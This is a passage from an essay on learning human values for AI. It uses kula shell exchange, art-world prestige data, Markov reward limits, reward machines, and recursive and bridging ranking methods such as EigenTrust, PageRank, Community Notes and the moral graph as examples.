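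Richer models also have a drawback, because they can be too flexible. Suppose someone buys ten apples and then two oranges. Tan and colleagues point out that an unrestricted utility function can explain this by giving a score of 1 only to that exact sequence of purchases, which fits perfectly but is useless. Their own preferred models need some restriction too, and so would any learner based on Munn's account of Gawa. Simple rewards leave out a great deal, including anything that depends on the past, such as keeping a promise, unless the designer includes the relevant history in each state. But their simplicity makes it possible to learn them from a modest amount of data.

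Tan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. An assistant would try to be a good assistant instead of maximising somebody's satisfaction. Much of the evidence about those standards would still come from people comparing outputs. Tan and colleagues argue that current methods already work like this, because people who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge how helpful or harmless each answer is, and the one they rate highest may not be the one they would want for themselves. On this point the critics and the defenders disagree less about which data to collect than about how to interpret them.

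### What a preference dataset records

According to Smart and colleagues, the record of each comparison used to train a reward model usually contains only a prompt, two responses from a language model and the rater's choice. Only 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of raters, which was usually below 100.

Suppose the prompt asks for a eulogy. The table compares what datasets usually record with what a learner would need if a eulogy's worth depends on how the mourners receive it. The table follows the general description above, and individual datasets may record more, especially about the raters.

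| | Usual record | What the learner would need |
|---|---|---|
| Options | The prompt and two responses | The drafts the speaker considered |
| Choice | The response the rater picked | The draft the speaker read out |
| Chooser | Sometimes the number of raters | Who the speaker is |
| Relationship | Nothing | What the speaker was to the dead person and to the mourners |
| Witnesses | Nothing | Who came, who stayed away, and who would hear about it |
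| Response | Nothing | What the mourners said and did afterwards |
| Later fate | Nothing | Whether the family kept the text, read it again or quarrelled over it |

The armshell and deceived-giver cases showed that the information in the rows marked "nothing" is necessary. It also matters, though less, on the motivational reading. If the speaker wants the mourners' approval, a learner needs to know who the mourners are before it can advise on the text, and how they reacted before it can tell whether the advice was good.

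Adding columns for social recognition to an existing dataset of comparisons would mostly be pointless. A rater comparing eulogies has no connection with the dead person and won't read the eulogy to anyone. For most of these comparisons there was no funeral, so there are no mourners to ask. A company with a working chatbot is better placed because some of its users are about to give a eulogy. It can see which draft they asked it to polish, though it usually can't see what happened when they read it out.

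## The history of an object or act

An armshell can circulate for generations, unlike a eulogy, which a speaker reads once. Most of the events that made the shell famous happened before a learner starts watching, and the shell itself shows very little evidence of them.

### What a kula shell carries

Bronisław Malinowski, whose 1922 book made the kula famous, worked near the northern edge of the ring. He described lifelong partners passing round shells that nobody owned or could spend like money. About twenty ethnographers later worked in the region, and *New lessons from old shells* (Keesing, 2021) reviews their corrections to his account.

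The most important fact about a kula shell's history is whether its holder owes anything for it. A man who owes nothing for a shell holds it as his *kitoum* (the spelling varies from island to island). He can buy a pig or a canoe with it, give it to his in-laws, use it at a funeral or keep it. Frederick Damon found that on the island of Muyuw every kula shell is somebody's kitoum, though people often don't know whose. Keesing notes that people may even describe the same shell as the kitoum of several men at once.

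The man with three eager partners seemed to have four options. If the shell is his kitoum, he has many more. If it isn't, keeping it could mean defaulting on a debt. So two men can make identical gifts of identical shells and reveal different things about what they value.

A shell also has a path, the chain of partners along which it travels. Shirley Campbell, who worked on Vakuta, found that men set up paths and abandon them as their interests change. Their real competitors are their fellow villagers, who want the same shells. A man can use a shell at home to get yams, land or magic. So the path a shell took is evidence of who is allied with whom.

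The better shells have names and ranks. Mosko's *Baloma* draws on fieldwork that began in 2006 in Omarakana, the Trobriand village where Malinowski started. People there distinguish high-ranking shells, which travel on stable paths that chiefs control, from lower-ranking ones, which are much more likely to go astray. Whoever receives a shell and passes it on adds his name to its lore. Munn found that on Gawa, shells and men both start out unknown and gain renown as their transactions multiply. This makes it hard to say how much of a shell's value comes from its holders and how much of their fame comes from the shell.

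Ethnographers disagree about some of this. The economic anthropologist Christopher Gregory argued that a gift of this kind always remains attached to its giver, but newer fieldwork suggests that a necklace becomes the recipient's kitoum once he has made a proper return. Many ethnographers classified the shells as male or female, whereas *They Spear, Hit Again, Bite, Get Engaged and Sometimes Marry* treats gender as a flexible figure of speech that traders use to build trust. If that is right, a designer who added a "gender" column to the data would be treating a way of talking as a property of the shell.

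Mosko disagrees with Malinowski mainly about the dead, who in Mosko's account take part in every kula gift as ancestral spirits and have exchanges of their own. About twenty Trobriand Islanders who read Malinowski's book in the early 1970s made a related criticism, that he had missed that a man whose name the kula preserves escapes the cycle of rebirth. To them, a record of shells without the holders' names would have left out much of the kula's purpose.

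### Ranking unique histories

Marilyn Strathern, who worked in Mount Hagen in the Papua New Guinea Highlands, makes history central to value by treating value as a comparison between a thing and its source. Graeber (2002), in *Toward an Anthropological Theory of Value*, illustrates this with a pig. Someone who asks for a man's pig sees it as the product of an earlier relationship, perhaps the man's marriage to the woman who raised it or his exchange with whoever gave it to him. The person asking also sees that the pig can be detached from that relationship and become part of a new one. People and things therefore have several "sources", and no single maker has the right to decide what they mean.

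Graeber objects that unique histories are hard to rank against each other. If two shells get their value from descending from different sets of relationships, it isn't obvious why either should be worth more. Yet kula traders rank shells all the time. Strathern could perhaps reply that her theory is about what value means to people, and that ranking is a separate matter. But a value learner has to rank shells to predict which one a man will go after, and for that it needs something that their different histories have in common.

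### Two shells that look the same

*The Man with the Golden Helmet* was for decades the most famous artwork in Berlin, and people believed that Rembrandt had painted it. In the 1980s evidence emerged that he hadn't. Fraiberger, Sinatra and colleagues (2018) point out in *Quantifying reputation and success in art* that the painting then lost much of its artistic and economic value, although the picture itself had not changed. A learner that saw only the picture would have had no reason to change the score it gave the painting.

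Suppose two kinds of armshell have the same shape and are equally common, but traders value the kind with a famous history at 10 and the other at 2. A learner that observes only shape will do best, on average, by predicting 6 for both. It will be wrong by 4 each time, and more data of the same kind will only bring its estimate closer to 6. A reward model that observes only shape and is trained on comparisons must also give both kinds the same score, so it predicts even odds between them even if traders always pick the famous one.

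Whether two shells count as the same also depends on who sorts them. Margócsy, a historian of science, describes how European museum curators and dealers turned *Spondylus* shells, which Malinowski considered essential to the kula, into either unique specimens or duplicates.

A reward is *Markovian* if the present state is enough to determine it. If the state lists only the shape and current holder of each shell, the rewards of the kula are not Markovian. This is partly because the list omits the traders' memories, which are also part of the present state. A learner that could read those memories might not need the past. Since it can't read them, it has to infer from past events what people now remember.

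The history people remember may also be false. On the constitutive reading, value arguably depends on the history the audience believes, so the painting really was more valuable in 1970 than in 1990. On the evidential reading, the admiration of 1970 was partly a mistake. A learner that might face either case has to keep what happened separate from what people believe happened.

### What a Markov reward cannot express

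Imagine a custom under which a man with two overseas partners, A and B, gives away one good armshell a year and must not give to the same partner two years running. Over two years he may give to A and then B, or to B and then A. A Markov reward for this custom would score each gift only by its year and partner, with a₁ or b₁ in the first year and a₂ or b₂ in the second.

The acceptable courses then total a₁ + b₂ and b₁ + a₂. The unacceptable ones total a₁ + a₂ and b₁ + b₂. Both pairs of totals have the same sum, so the acceptable courses cannot both score higher than the unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the designer chooses.

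Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that problems of this kind are quite general. They considered three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies (a policy assigns an action to every state), a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each definition, there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is only the current square. Going north from one square is right only if the agent also goes north from every other square, and the current square doesn't show whether it does.

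They also tested random tasks in tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some tasks had no Markov reward. Their polynomial-time algorithm finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. But it needs a finite environment that the designer fully understands, which rules out the kula.

According to a later theorem, which Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, a Markov reward is enough exactly when a person's preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility and a fifth, "temporal γ-indifference". Roughly, the fifth requires that putting the same first step in front of two futures changes the difference in value between them only by the discount factor. Preferences about kula shells probably violate it. Whether later holders pass a shell on or lose it matters a lot if a great man takes it in the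 first step, but much less if a nobody does.

### Three repairs and what they cost

The most direct fix is to include the history in the state. For the two-partner custom, the state only needs to add who received last year's shell. Including a shell's whole chain of holders adds far more possible states. With 20 possible holders at each of 5 transfers, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible paths, and the real kula has thousands of participants. A learner with complete records of 3,000 shells would have seen fewer than 0.1% of the 3.2 million paths, and hardly any of them twice.

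A *reward machine* replaces the full history with a summary. *RM-VLM* (2026) defines it as a finite set of nodes, a rule for moving between them when certain events happen, and a reward for each move. The current node is the summary, so the reward becomes Markovian once the learner knows both the node and the ordinary state. A crude machine for armshells might replace the 3.2 million paths with three nodes: obscure, known and famous. A shell would move up when a leading man passed it on, and down when somebody hoarded it for years.

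A designer can write such a machine by hand, but a learner can sometimes infer it from behaviour. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) start from the observation that if an expert behaves differently in the same situation after two different histories, those histories must lead to different nodes. Likewise, if a trader treats two apparently identical shells differently, the shells' histories probably differ in a way that matters to him.

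Shehab and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that patrolled four rooms in a grid of 16 squares. From histories of up to nine steps, the algorithm inferred which squares belonged to which room and in what order the robot visited them. But those histories produced about 414 million pairs that had to lead to different nodes, and storing them took almost 25 gigabytes. A version that queried only the most informative histories needed about 292,000 pairs and found the right answer in 96.6% of trials with the better of two settings.

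They also proved that a history is always long enough if its length equals the number of states multiplied by the square of the largest number of nodes the machine might have. With 20 holders and three nodes, that is 180 transfers. The patrol robot needed far fewer steps than its own limit of 256, so shells may also need far fewer than 180 transfers. But the method assumes that the learner knows exactly how the expert behaves after each history, and noise can be a serious problem for learned machines. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that when rewards are noisy, either no ordinary machine fits the data or the learned machine becomes enormous because it encodes random variation as if it were meaningful. The paper's remedy is to build randomness into the machine's rewards.

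A third repair is to ask people to judge whole trajectories. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) notes that such methods usually assume people judge a trajectory by adding up a reward for each step. Under that assumption, the arithmetic of the two partners still applies, and the learner would fail on that custom even if raters judged every two-year history perfectly. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) drops the assumption and lets the reward for a step depend on earlier steps, so the model must also learn what to remember from them.

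All three repairs need a summary if histories are long, and choosing what to keep in it assumes a theory of value. A designer who keeps only the highest-ranking past holder assumes that a holder's prestige passes to the object. Counting the islands a shell has reached is closer to Munn's account of Gawa. Strathern would presumably want to keep the relationships that produced the object, and a critic who thinks exchange hides women's work would want to know who raised the pig. A trader about to buy a canoe might care mostly whether the shell is his kitoum. Letting an algorithm choose the summary avoids some of these arguments, but the algorithm can use only the events that somebody decided to record.

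### Half a million artists

The study by Fraiberger and colleagues shows how well a very crude summary can work. Its data came from the art company Magnus and covered 496,354 artists in 143 countries between 1980 and 2016. The data included 787,473 exhibitions at 16,002 galleries and 7,568 museums, and 127,208 auctions.

To measure prestige, Fraiberger and colleagues drew a link from one institution to another whenever an artist exhibited first at one and then at the other. An institution ranks high if its artists arrive from other high-ranking institutions. The calculation doesn't use prices, but the resulting ranks correlated at 0.88 with ranks based on sales. In their supplement, they report a correlation of only 0.47 with grades given by Magnus's experts.

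An artist's initial reputation was the average prestige of their first five exhibitions. "High" meant an average in the top 20% of institutions and "low" an average in the bottom 40%. The table compares the two groups. The rows on final reputation cover only artists born between 1950 and 1990 who had at least ten exhibitions, so they leave out many who gave up early.

| | High initial reputation | Low initial reputation |
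|---|---|---|
| Still exhibiting ten years after the fifth exhibition | 39% | 14% |
| Last five exhibitions in the top 20%, on average | 58.6% | 10.2% |
| Average highest gallery price | $193,064 | $40,476 |

Fraiberger and colleagues then tried to predict careers from the first five exhibitions. Their first model was memoryless, so an artist's next venue depended only on the present one. It sent everybody towards institutions of middling prestige, which is not what happens. The second model added one number, the average prestige of the artist's past exhibitions:

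P(next venue | career so far) ∝ P(next venue | present venue) × μ(prestige of next venue, average past prestige)

The factor μ measures how much more or less often artists with that past exhibit at that level than artists in general do. For artists whose past average was around the top tenth, the model weighted another high-prestige venue 42 times as heavily as a low-prestige one. This version reproduced the tendency of artists who start at the top to stay there. Including more past exhibitions in the average improved the predictions up to the last 12, but not beyond. So the career is roughly Markovian if the state includes that average. The model predicts only levels of prestige, though, and within two years it was almost never right about the particular institution.

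None of this shows that early exhibitions cause later success. Curators may have picked talented artists who would have done well anyway. ArtsJournal's *identification please* (2018) makes this criticism, and adds that more data of the same kind won't help, because both explanations would fit it. Fraiberger and colleagues reply in part that talent should not depend on country of origin, whereas initial reputation clearly does. This is decent evidence that access is unequal, but it doesn't show how much an early exhibition at a great museum would help a given artist. Their data don't include institutions' reasons for choosing artists. The researchers suggest lotteries that would give some underrepresented artists access to prestigious venues, which would also be a good way to measure the effect of exhibiting there.

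The records are also incomplete. For a sample of 678 artists, they contained on average 71% of the exhibitions listed on the artist's own website. Exhibitions at minor galleries were more likely to be missing, which could make some artists' early careers look more prestigious than they were.

### A minimal record

Six fields would be enough to start recording the history of a thing. The art-career data had roughly half of them.

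| Field | For an armshell | In the art-career data |
|---|---|---|
| Giver | The man who hands it over, and anyone with a claim on it | The artist |
| Receiver | The partner | The gallery or museum |
| Thing | This particular shell, with its name | Missing for exhibitions, which list artists and not works |
| Time | The date of the gift | The date of the exhibition |
| Witnesses | Those present, and those who hear of it later | Missing |
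| Response | Praise, a return gift or silence | Only prices and later exhibitions |

The first entry for any object should name everyone who made it, including people who never appear at the ceremony. For an act such as a feast, the act itself is the "thing" recorded, and each retelling counts as a transfer from a teller to a listener. The response field has to stay open because an acknowledgement can arrive years later. A learner would still have to decide how much each holder's or witness's standing matters.

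The first four fields are getting easier to fill. In *Quantifying NFT-driven networks in crypto art*, Vasan, Janosov and Barabási (2022) used the digital tokens that represent artworks to map over 48,000 digital works by more than 15,000 artists on a single sales platform. In the wider art world, they note, dealings between artists, collectors and curators mostly go undocumented. But a sales ledger does not record who was impressed by a purchase or who laughed at it.

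### Other people's histories

A relational history includes information about other people. If a trader agrees to share his record of 30 gifts, and each involved one partner and ten witnesses, he may expose up to 330 other people who did not agree to share anything. In the art-career study, Magnus assembled the exhibition histories from institutions' websites, so artists could likewise end up in the data without taking part.

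Removing the names would do little to protect the holders' privacy. If all 3.2 million paths were equally likely, only one or two pairs among 3,000 shells would share a path. Real paths overlap more, but somebody who knew a few of a shell's holders could often pick it out and then read off the rest. The variety that makes histories hard to learn from also makes them hard to anonymise. A short summary such as "famous" protects people better, but it requires deciding in advance what matters about the past.

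Deleting one person's data also harms others, because it leaves a gap in the history of every shell he handled, and later holders lose part of what made their shells worth having.

Kula traders want their names to travel, but they don't want everything about their dealings known. People on Muyuw say that the only way to get ahead in the kula is to lie, and a man with three partners after the same shell has good reasons not to let them compare what he told each of them. A complete public record would make that secrecy impossible, which would change the kula somewhat.

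## Whose acknowledgement counts

A complete list of the witnesses to a gift would include people whose opinion means nothing to the giver. If Graeber is right that actors take some people's assessments seriously and never think about other people's, a learner can't just count the witnesses who acknowledge the gift.

When a doctoral student defends her thesis, the spectators might be a few friends and a man with no interest in her work. The audience she has in mind may be a teacher who died last year, or a rival in another country who will read the thesis looking for mistakes. Two examiners have the power to confer the token, in this case a degree. An observer could identify the spectators from a video and the examiners from the university's rules, but only the student knows whom she has in mind.

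These roles can overlap. The partner who receives an armshell is a spectator, probably one of the people the giver wants to impress, and the only man who can give the necklace owed in return. Among the Kayapo, only certain kin can give a child a beautiful name, but the whole village dances, so a learner that recorded only the tokens would miss the dancers. A degree lets thousands of people who will never read the thesis rely on the examiners' verdict, so a learner that counts degrees mostly depends on the examiners' judgment.

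### Asking people whom they have in mind

The easiest way to find a person's imagined audience is to ask them. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who studies social norms, uses the term "reference network" for the people whose behaviour and opinions matter to someone making a particular decision. The network changes with the decision. A farmer might look to his neighbours to decide when to plant, and to his mother's relatives, some of whom live abroad, to decide whom his daughter should marry.

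Bicchieri separates several questions that a careless survey would combine: what you think a person should do, what you expect the people in your network to do, and what you expect them to think you should do. Researchers can then ask members of the network what they think, and pay respondents for guessing those answers correctly, which gives respondents a reason to guess carefully. To check whether these expectations affect behaviour, researchers can describe someone like the respondent in a village where most people approve of an action, then in one where most disapprove, and ask what that person would do in each. If the answer is the same, the network's opinion probably isn't affecting the choice.

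A learner could ask the man with the armshell who will hear about his gift, who would have thought less of him for keeping it, and what he expects them to say. It could then visit those people, which would uncover the partner who put the shell in a basket and told nobody. The man's answers would also give the learner the main thing it needs on the looser constitutive reading, where an imagined audience is enough.

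The method has gaps. Kula traders have reasons to lie about whom they hope to impress, and many people would rather not admit that they want to impress anyone. A learner can record what the student thinks her dead teacher would have said, but it can't check whether she is right. Respondents also won't name people who never cross their minds. An anthropologist listing her reference network would leave out the janitors in Graeber's example. That omission is correct if the learner is only predicting what she will do. If it then uses her list to decide whose opinion of the university should count, it repeats her snobbery by excluding the janitors.

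### Weighting people by their standing

A list of names doesn't show how much each person's acknowledgement is worth. Praise from a famous kula trader adds more to a man's fame than praise from a beginner, but the trader is famous largely because other traders acknowledge him. So a person's standing depends on the standing of the people who acknowledge him. The ranking of galleries and museums in the study of half a million artists was circular in the same way.

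The circle is harmless mathematically. Let m(i, j) be the share of person i's acknowledgement that goes to person j, so that each person's shares add up to 1. Let x(j) be j's standing, with everyone's standing also adding up to 1. Then require

x(j) = Σᵢ x(i) · m(i, j)

In words, each person's standing is the sum of what others give, weighted by the standing of the givers. A set of scores that satisfies this for everyone at once is a fixed point, because putting the scores into the right-hand side returns the same scores. (In linear algebra it is an eigenvector, which explains some of the names below.)

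In a group of four people, A gives all their acknowledgement to B, and B splits theirs equally between A and C. C gives all of theirs to A, and D gives all of theirs to C. Nobody acknowledges D.

| | Gives to | Receives, counting everyone equally | Weighted standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| B | A and C, half each | 1 | 0.4 |
| C | A | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| D | C | 0 | 0 |

A's standing of 0.4 is half of B's standing plus all of C's, or 0.2 + 0.2. Before weighting, A and C look equally well regarded and B is behind them. After weighting, B ties with A because B's only admirer is A. C drops to half of A's standing because most of C's support came from D.

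If D stopped praising C and praised B instead, no score in the table would change. Whether or not this wrongs D, the learner can lose information, because D may be the only person who has watched C cook and look after children. On the evidential reading, there is no reason to discard what D saw unless D is a bad judge, and the equation includes no test of that. On the constitutive reading, giving D's praise zero weight could be correct, if standing in this arena comes only from people who already have it.

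### Trusted seeds and colluding friends

The equation is also easy to cheat. Suppose two friends, E and F, acknowledge only each other, and A starts giving E a tenth of A's acknowledgement. Standing flows into the pair and never leaves. At the fixed point, E and F hold all of it and everyone else has zero.

Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina dealt with this problem in EigenTrust, an algorithm they published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, where some users passed off junk as music. Each user scored the others by satisfactory downloads minus unsatisfactory ones, with negative totals set to zero. The algorithm turned these scores into shares and then added a small group of users whom the designers trusted in advance:

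x(j) = (1 − a) · Σᵢ x(i) · m(i, j) + a · p(j)

Here p divides one unit of trust among the chosen "seeds", and the parameter a sets how much the seeds matter. With a = 0.2 and A as the only seed, E and F together have 17% of the standing instead of all of it.

The seeds also affect honest people. The next table goes back to the original four, again with a = 0.2. Spreading the trust equally over everybody is the basic idea of PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages.

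| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No seeds | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Everyone a seed | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| A the only seed | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0 |
| D the only seed | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

B ranks well above C if the designer trusts A, but C ranks above B if the designer trusts D, even though nobody's acknowledgements have changed. The EigenTrust paper suggests trusting the first few users of a network, who have little reason to damage what they built. That is sensible for file-sharing, but it is much less clear whom to trust in an art world or on an island. Whoever makes that choice has partly decided whose acknowledgement counts before looking at any data.

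In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, only half joking, applied the same mathematics to ethics and called the result "eigenmorality". It defines a moral person as someone who cooperates with other moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones. Aaronson and a student, Tyler Singer-Clark, tried two versions on computer programs playing repeated games in which each player can cooperate or cheat. Both versions give credit for cooperating with good players, but "eigenmoses" also penalises cooperating with bad ones, while "eigenjesus" doesn't.

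Eigenmorality fails badly when a large majority treat one another well but join in persecuting a small minority that refuses to cooperate with them. The majority can score as moral and the minority as immoral, because the equation rewards agreement with the largest well-connected group. The equation also can't distinguish a ring of cheats from a small school of scholars who cite one another because nobody else understands the work.

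### Agreement between opponents

Another approach is to give weight to praise from people who usually disagree with each other. Community Notes, the fact-checking system that Twitter (now X) launched in 2021 as Birdwatch, uses this idea. Users write short notes under misleading posts, other users rate the notes, and the system publishes a note only if raters with opposing viewpoints support it.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the algorithm, which predicts the rating that user u gives to note n:

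r̂(u, n) = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) · f(n)

A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0 for "not helpful" and, in later versions, 0.5 for "somewhat helpful". μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i(u) is the rater's leniency. f(u) and f(n) are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The algorithm estimates these positions from who rated what, without being given anyone's political leaning.

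The note's intercept, i(n), is the support that leniency and shared viewpoint cannot explain. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes it as how helpful people find the note regardless of viewpoint. X publishes a note if its intercept reaches about 0.40.

The algorithm picks the numbers that best fit the ratings, with a penalty for large values. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the penalties as 0.15 for intercepts and 0.03 for viewpoints. The penalty on intercepts is five times as large, so when either could explain the praise for a note, the algorithm mostly attributes it to viewpoint. In the invented example below, μ is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient, and each rater is at +1 or −1 on the scale.

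| Ratings | Note's intercept | Published? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 raters at +1, all "helpful" | About 0.1 | No |
| 5 raters at each end, all "helpful" | Over 0.6 | Yes |
| 5 raters at each end, one end "helpful", the other "not helpful" | Under 0.2 | No |

Ten people who normally disagree can therefore outvote a hundred who think alike. D would do much better here than under recursive weighting, because it doesn't matter that nobody acknowledges D. If D's viewpoint is rare among a note's supporters, D's approval may be decisive.

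There is reasonable evidence that the method works for its original purpose. In survey experiments, people with diverse politics found the notes it selected helpful, and Wojcik and colleagues report that it did better than a simple supermajority rule. Twitter users who saw the notes were also significantly less likely to reshare the annotated posts.

The drawback is that most notes go unpublished. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, counted 1.85 million notes and 126.9 million ratings up to January 2025. Almost 60% of the ratings were "helpful", but only 7.9% of the notes had reached published status, and 88.1% were still waiting for more ratings. Delay also reduces a note's effect. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, cite an earlier finding that posts get about 50% fewer reposts if a note arrives within 12 hours, but less than 10%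 fewer if it takes about 48 hours.

An attacker can also fake opponents by opening several accounts, rating old notes so that the algorithm places the accounts at different points on the scale, and then having them all praise the same new note. In a simulation by Selvam and colleagues, 100 accounts that each rated 100 notes covered most of the range of real users. Among notes with at least ten ratings and below-median scores, fewer than ten well-chosen extra ratings could push up to 10.7% over the threshold. In some cases, even a "not helpful" rating raised a note's score. These figures are for the core algorithm without X's other defences, and the researchers, four of whom work on Community Notes, say that X has since deployed countermeasures.

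X has also reintroduced a form of weighting by standing. Since September 2022, a contributor's right to write notes has depended on agreeing with the system's eventual verdicts. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared the months before and after the change and found that the share of raters on the minority side of the scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. For 1,202 users active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how closely they shared the note's viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The researchers think minority raters started to vote with the majority to protect their standing.

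Other changes could explain some of this, since Elon Musk bought Twitter that October. The researchers found that existing users shifted more than new ones, which fits their account but doesn't prove it. If they are right, the rule damaged the independent disagreement that the algorithm relies on.

They propose to weight raters by consistency instead. Their algorithm adjusts for the note being rated and the rater's leniency and viewpoint, then gives more influence to raters whose remaining errors vary less, so someone who dissents predictably still has influence. This version predicted new ratings better than the deployed one, but a consistent rater may not be honest or well informed.

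For a value learner, the choice of scale may matter more than any of this. X keeps the viewpoint scale to a single dimension, partly to avoid fitting noise, so "opponents" means people who differ on the main dispute. If that dispute is between left and right, both sides can approve of a note that offends, for example, most people in the country it describes. On Gawa the main dispute might be between rival men, and praise from both sides would not show what the women thought.

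### Judging values instead of people

Some alignment researchers reject bridging for values, even if it works for facts. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argue that people's values improve as they learn, so choosing the values everybody already shares means choosing "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". They also complain that bridging produces vague statements. An earlier project that used a bridging method to write principles for a chatbot produced "The AI should be fun."

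Their alternative is the moral graph, a map of which values people consider wiser than others, and in what context. They define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when making a choice, where attending to them is part of living well and not only a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might consider whether it is open, which is only a practical matter, and whether it is intimate enough to talk, which reflects something they care about.

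The procedure has two stages. In the first, a participant picks a question a user might ask a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. GPT-4 interviews the participant about what the chatbot should consider. If the participant offers a slogan, GPT-4 asks about the participant's past choices and what mattered in them. It then writes a "values card", a short list of things to attend to, which the participant can correct. Software merges cards that express the same value.

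In the second stage, GPT-4 writes short stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another. Each participant reads three and says whether the person became wiser. If a majority say yes, the graph gets an arrow from the first value to the second, labelled with a context such as advising someone in distress. PageRank then finds the leading values for each context. If people judge value Q wiser than P, and others judge R wiser than Q, part of the score Q received from P passes to R.

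The recursion is therefore between values, not people. A participant whom nobody admires has the same vote on each story as anyone else, which avoids D's problem. But the map includes an arrow only if a majority votes for it, so it may not show that a minority thought the person in the story became more foolish.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and politics. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% finished with a values card. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle in the judgements of wisdom. Some 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had been placed fairly, including many whose value did not rank highest.

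They also report that the graph identified expertise without anyone appointing experts. In 60 conversations, a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and the most common value in these was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22%. As more participants joined, this value rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. This suggests that recursive weighting can raise a minority's voice as well as silence it, which would be important, but the evidence is one value in one scenario, and 22% of 60 conversations is about 13 people.

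The interviews may also remove some of the disagreement. One participant first said that abortion would be murder. After several questions, the participant accepted a card called "Religious Adherence", and the winning value in that part of the graph was about a personal relationship with faith and conscience. The researchers see this as moving past ideology to what people care about, and they found that people with more ideological first answers felt just as well represented as others. An opponent of abortion could reply that the claim about murder *was* what the participant cared about, and that the method had no way to record it.

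GPT-4 has a lot of influence at both stages, and the stories deliberately present each change of value as a plausible gain. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story could sway participants and that nobody has measured by how much. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) gives some reason to worry. However, its experiment involved only 53 people, mostly in their early twenties, and its chatbot was instructed to push their moral judgements up or down, whereas GPT-4 had no such instructions in the interviews.

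The trial also does not show whether the method works outside the United States, or how to resolve conflicts in which one side must lose. Representing Americans in general is different from finding the audience for a particular act. The girl in the example may care what her mother, her pastor and two friends think, and none of them took part in the trial.

Nobody seems to have shown yet that a model trained on a moral graph behaves better. Klingefjord raised money for such a model in a project described in *Wise AI*, but the project's final report gives no results. The fullest successor is *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a proposal that extends the approach from chatbots to markets and governments. It treats the moral graph as one of several "thick models of value", which record people's reasons as well as their choices. The proposal describes such models as still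 mostly theoretical, and lists as an open question whether the moral graph can work for larger and more diverse populations.

### Several arenas at once

So far each method has produced one ranking for each question. But people live in several arenas, and what is worth ranking differs between them. Graeber notes that people move from one arena to another without much sense of contradiction. A professor can care intensely about citations and, a few hours later, about a football team.

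He credits Max Weber with seeing two simultaneous contests. Members of a status group, such as doctors, monks or aristocratic officers, compete for esteem by their own standard. The group as a whole also competes to have the rest of society accept that standard as the highest one. Bourdieu's fields work in a similar way, because artists also have to defend art against people who would judge it by its price or its political use. Bourdieu admired Baudelaire's "art for art's sake" partly because it helped to defend art against such judgements.

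Graeber takes his best example from the anthropologist Daniel Wolk. In Weber's Germany, students in duelling societies fought with swords over insults to their honour. Members of street gangs in twentieth-century Chicago and Los Angeles fought with knives for much the same reasons, and the sequence of insult, challenge and fight was very similar. But the students, many of them aristocrats, were headed for high posts in the civil service, and their idea of honour was the most respected in German society, whereas most Americans consider the gangs' idea of honour contemptible.

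A learner that watched only the fights would have trouble explaining the difference. Recursive weighting doesn't explain it either. Ignoring the difference in time and place, suppose that two students acknowledge only each other and two gang members acknowledge only each other. The equation then has infinitely many solutions. For example, the students could share 90% of the standing and the gang members 10%, or the reverse, and each person's score would still equal the weighted acknowledgement they receive. The equation determines the ranking within each group, but not how the groups compare.

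The designer has to decide whose acknowledgement counts. Making everybody a seed divides standing by headcount, so a bigger gang would outrank a smaller duelling society. If the seeds are senior officials who admire duelling, the students get all the standing. Leaving out the seeds doesn't guarantee neutrality, because if one gang member gives even a hundredth of his acknowledgement to a student and gets none back, all the standing eventually passes to the students.

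Bridging isn't neutral either. It would favour whatever both groups admire, perhaps courage, and give a low score to anything only one of them understands, such as a duelling scar. That might be a good rule for notes under a post that millions will read, but it would work badly for art or science, where the people best able to judge new work may all belong to the same small circle. The moral graph does somewhat better because it ranks values separately for each context. However, somebody still has to decide which context a situation belongs to, and the parties to a dispute may disagree about that.

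According to Graeber, Turner holds that politics is always ultimately about defining what value is, not only accumulating it. If so, a designer who combines all arenas into one score has answered a political question, probably without noticing. A safer design would keep a separate score for each arena and record the arguments over how the arenas rank, including who says one should take priority over another, who goes along with it, and who has the power to make it happen.

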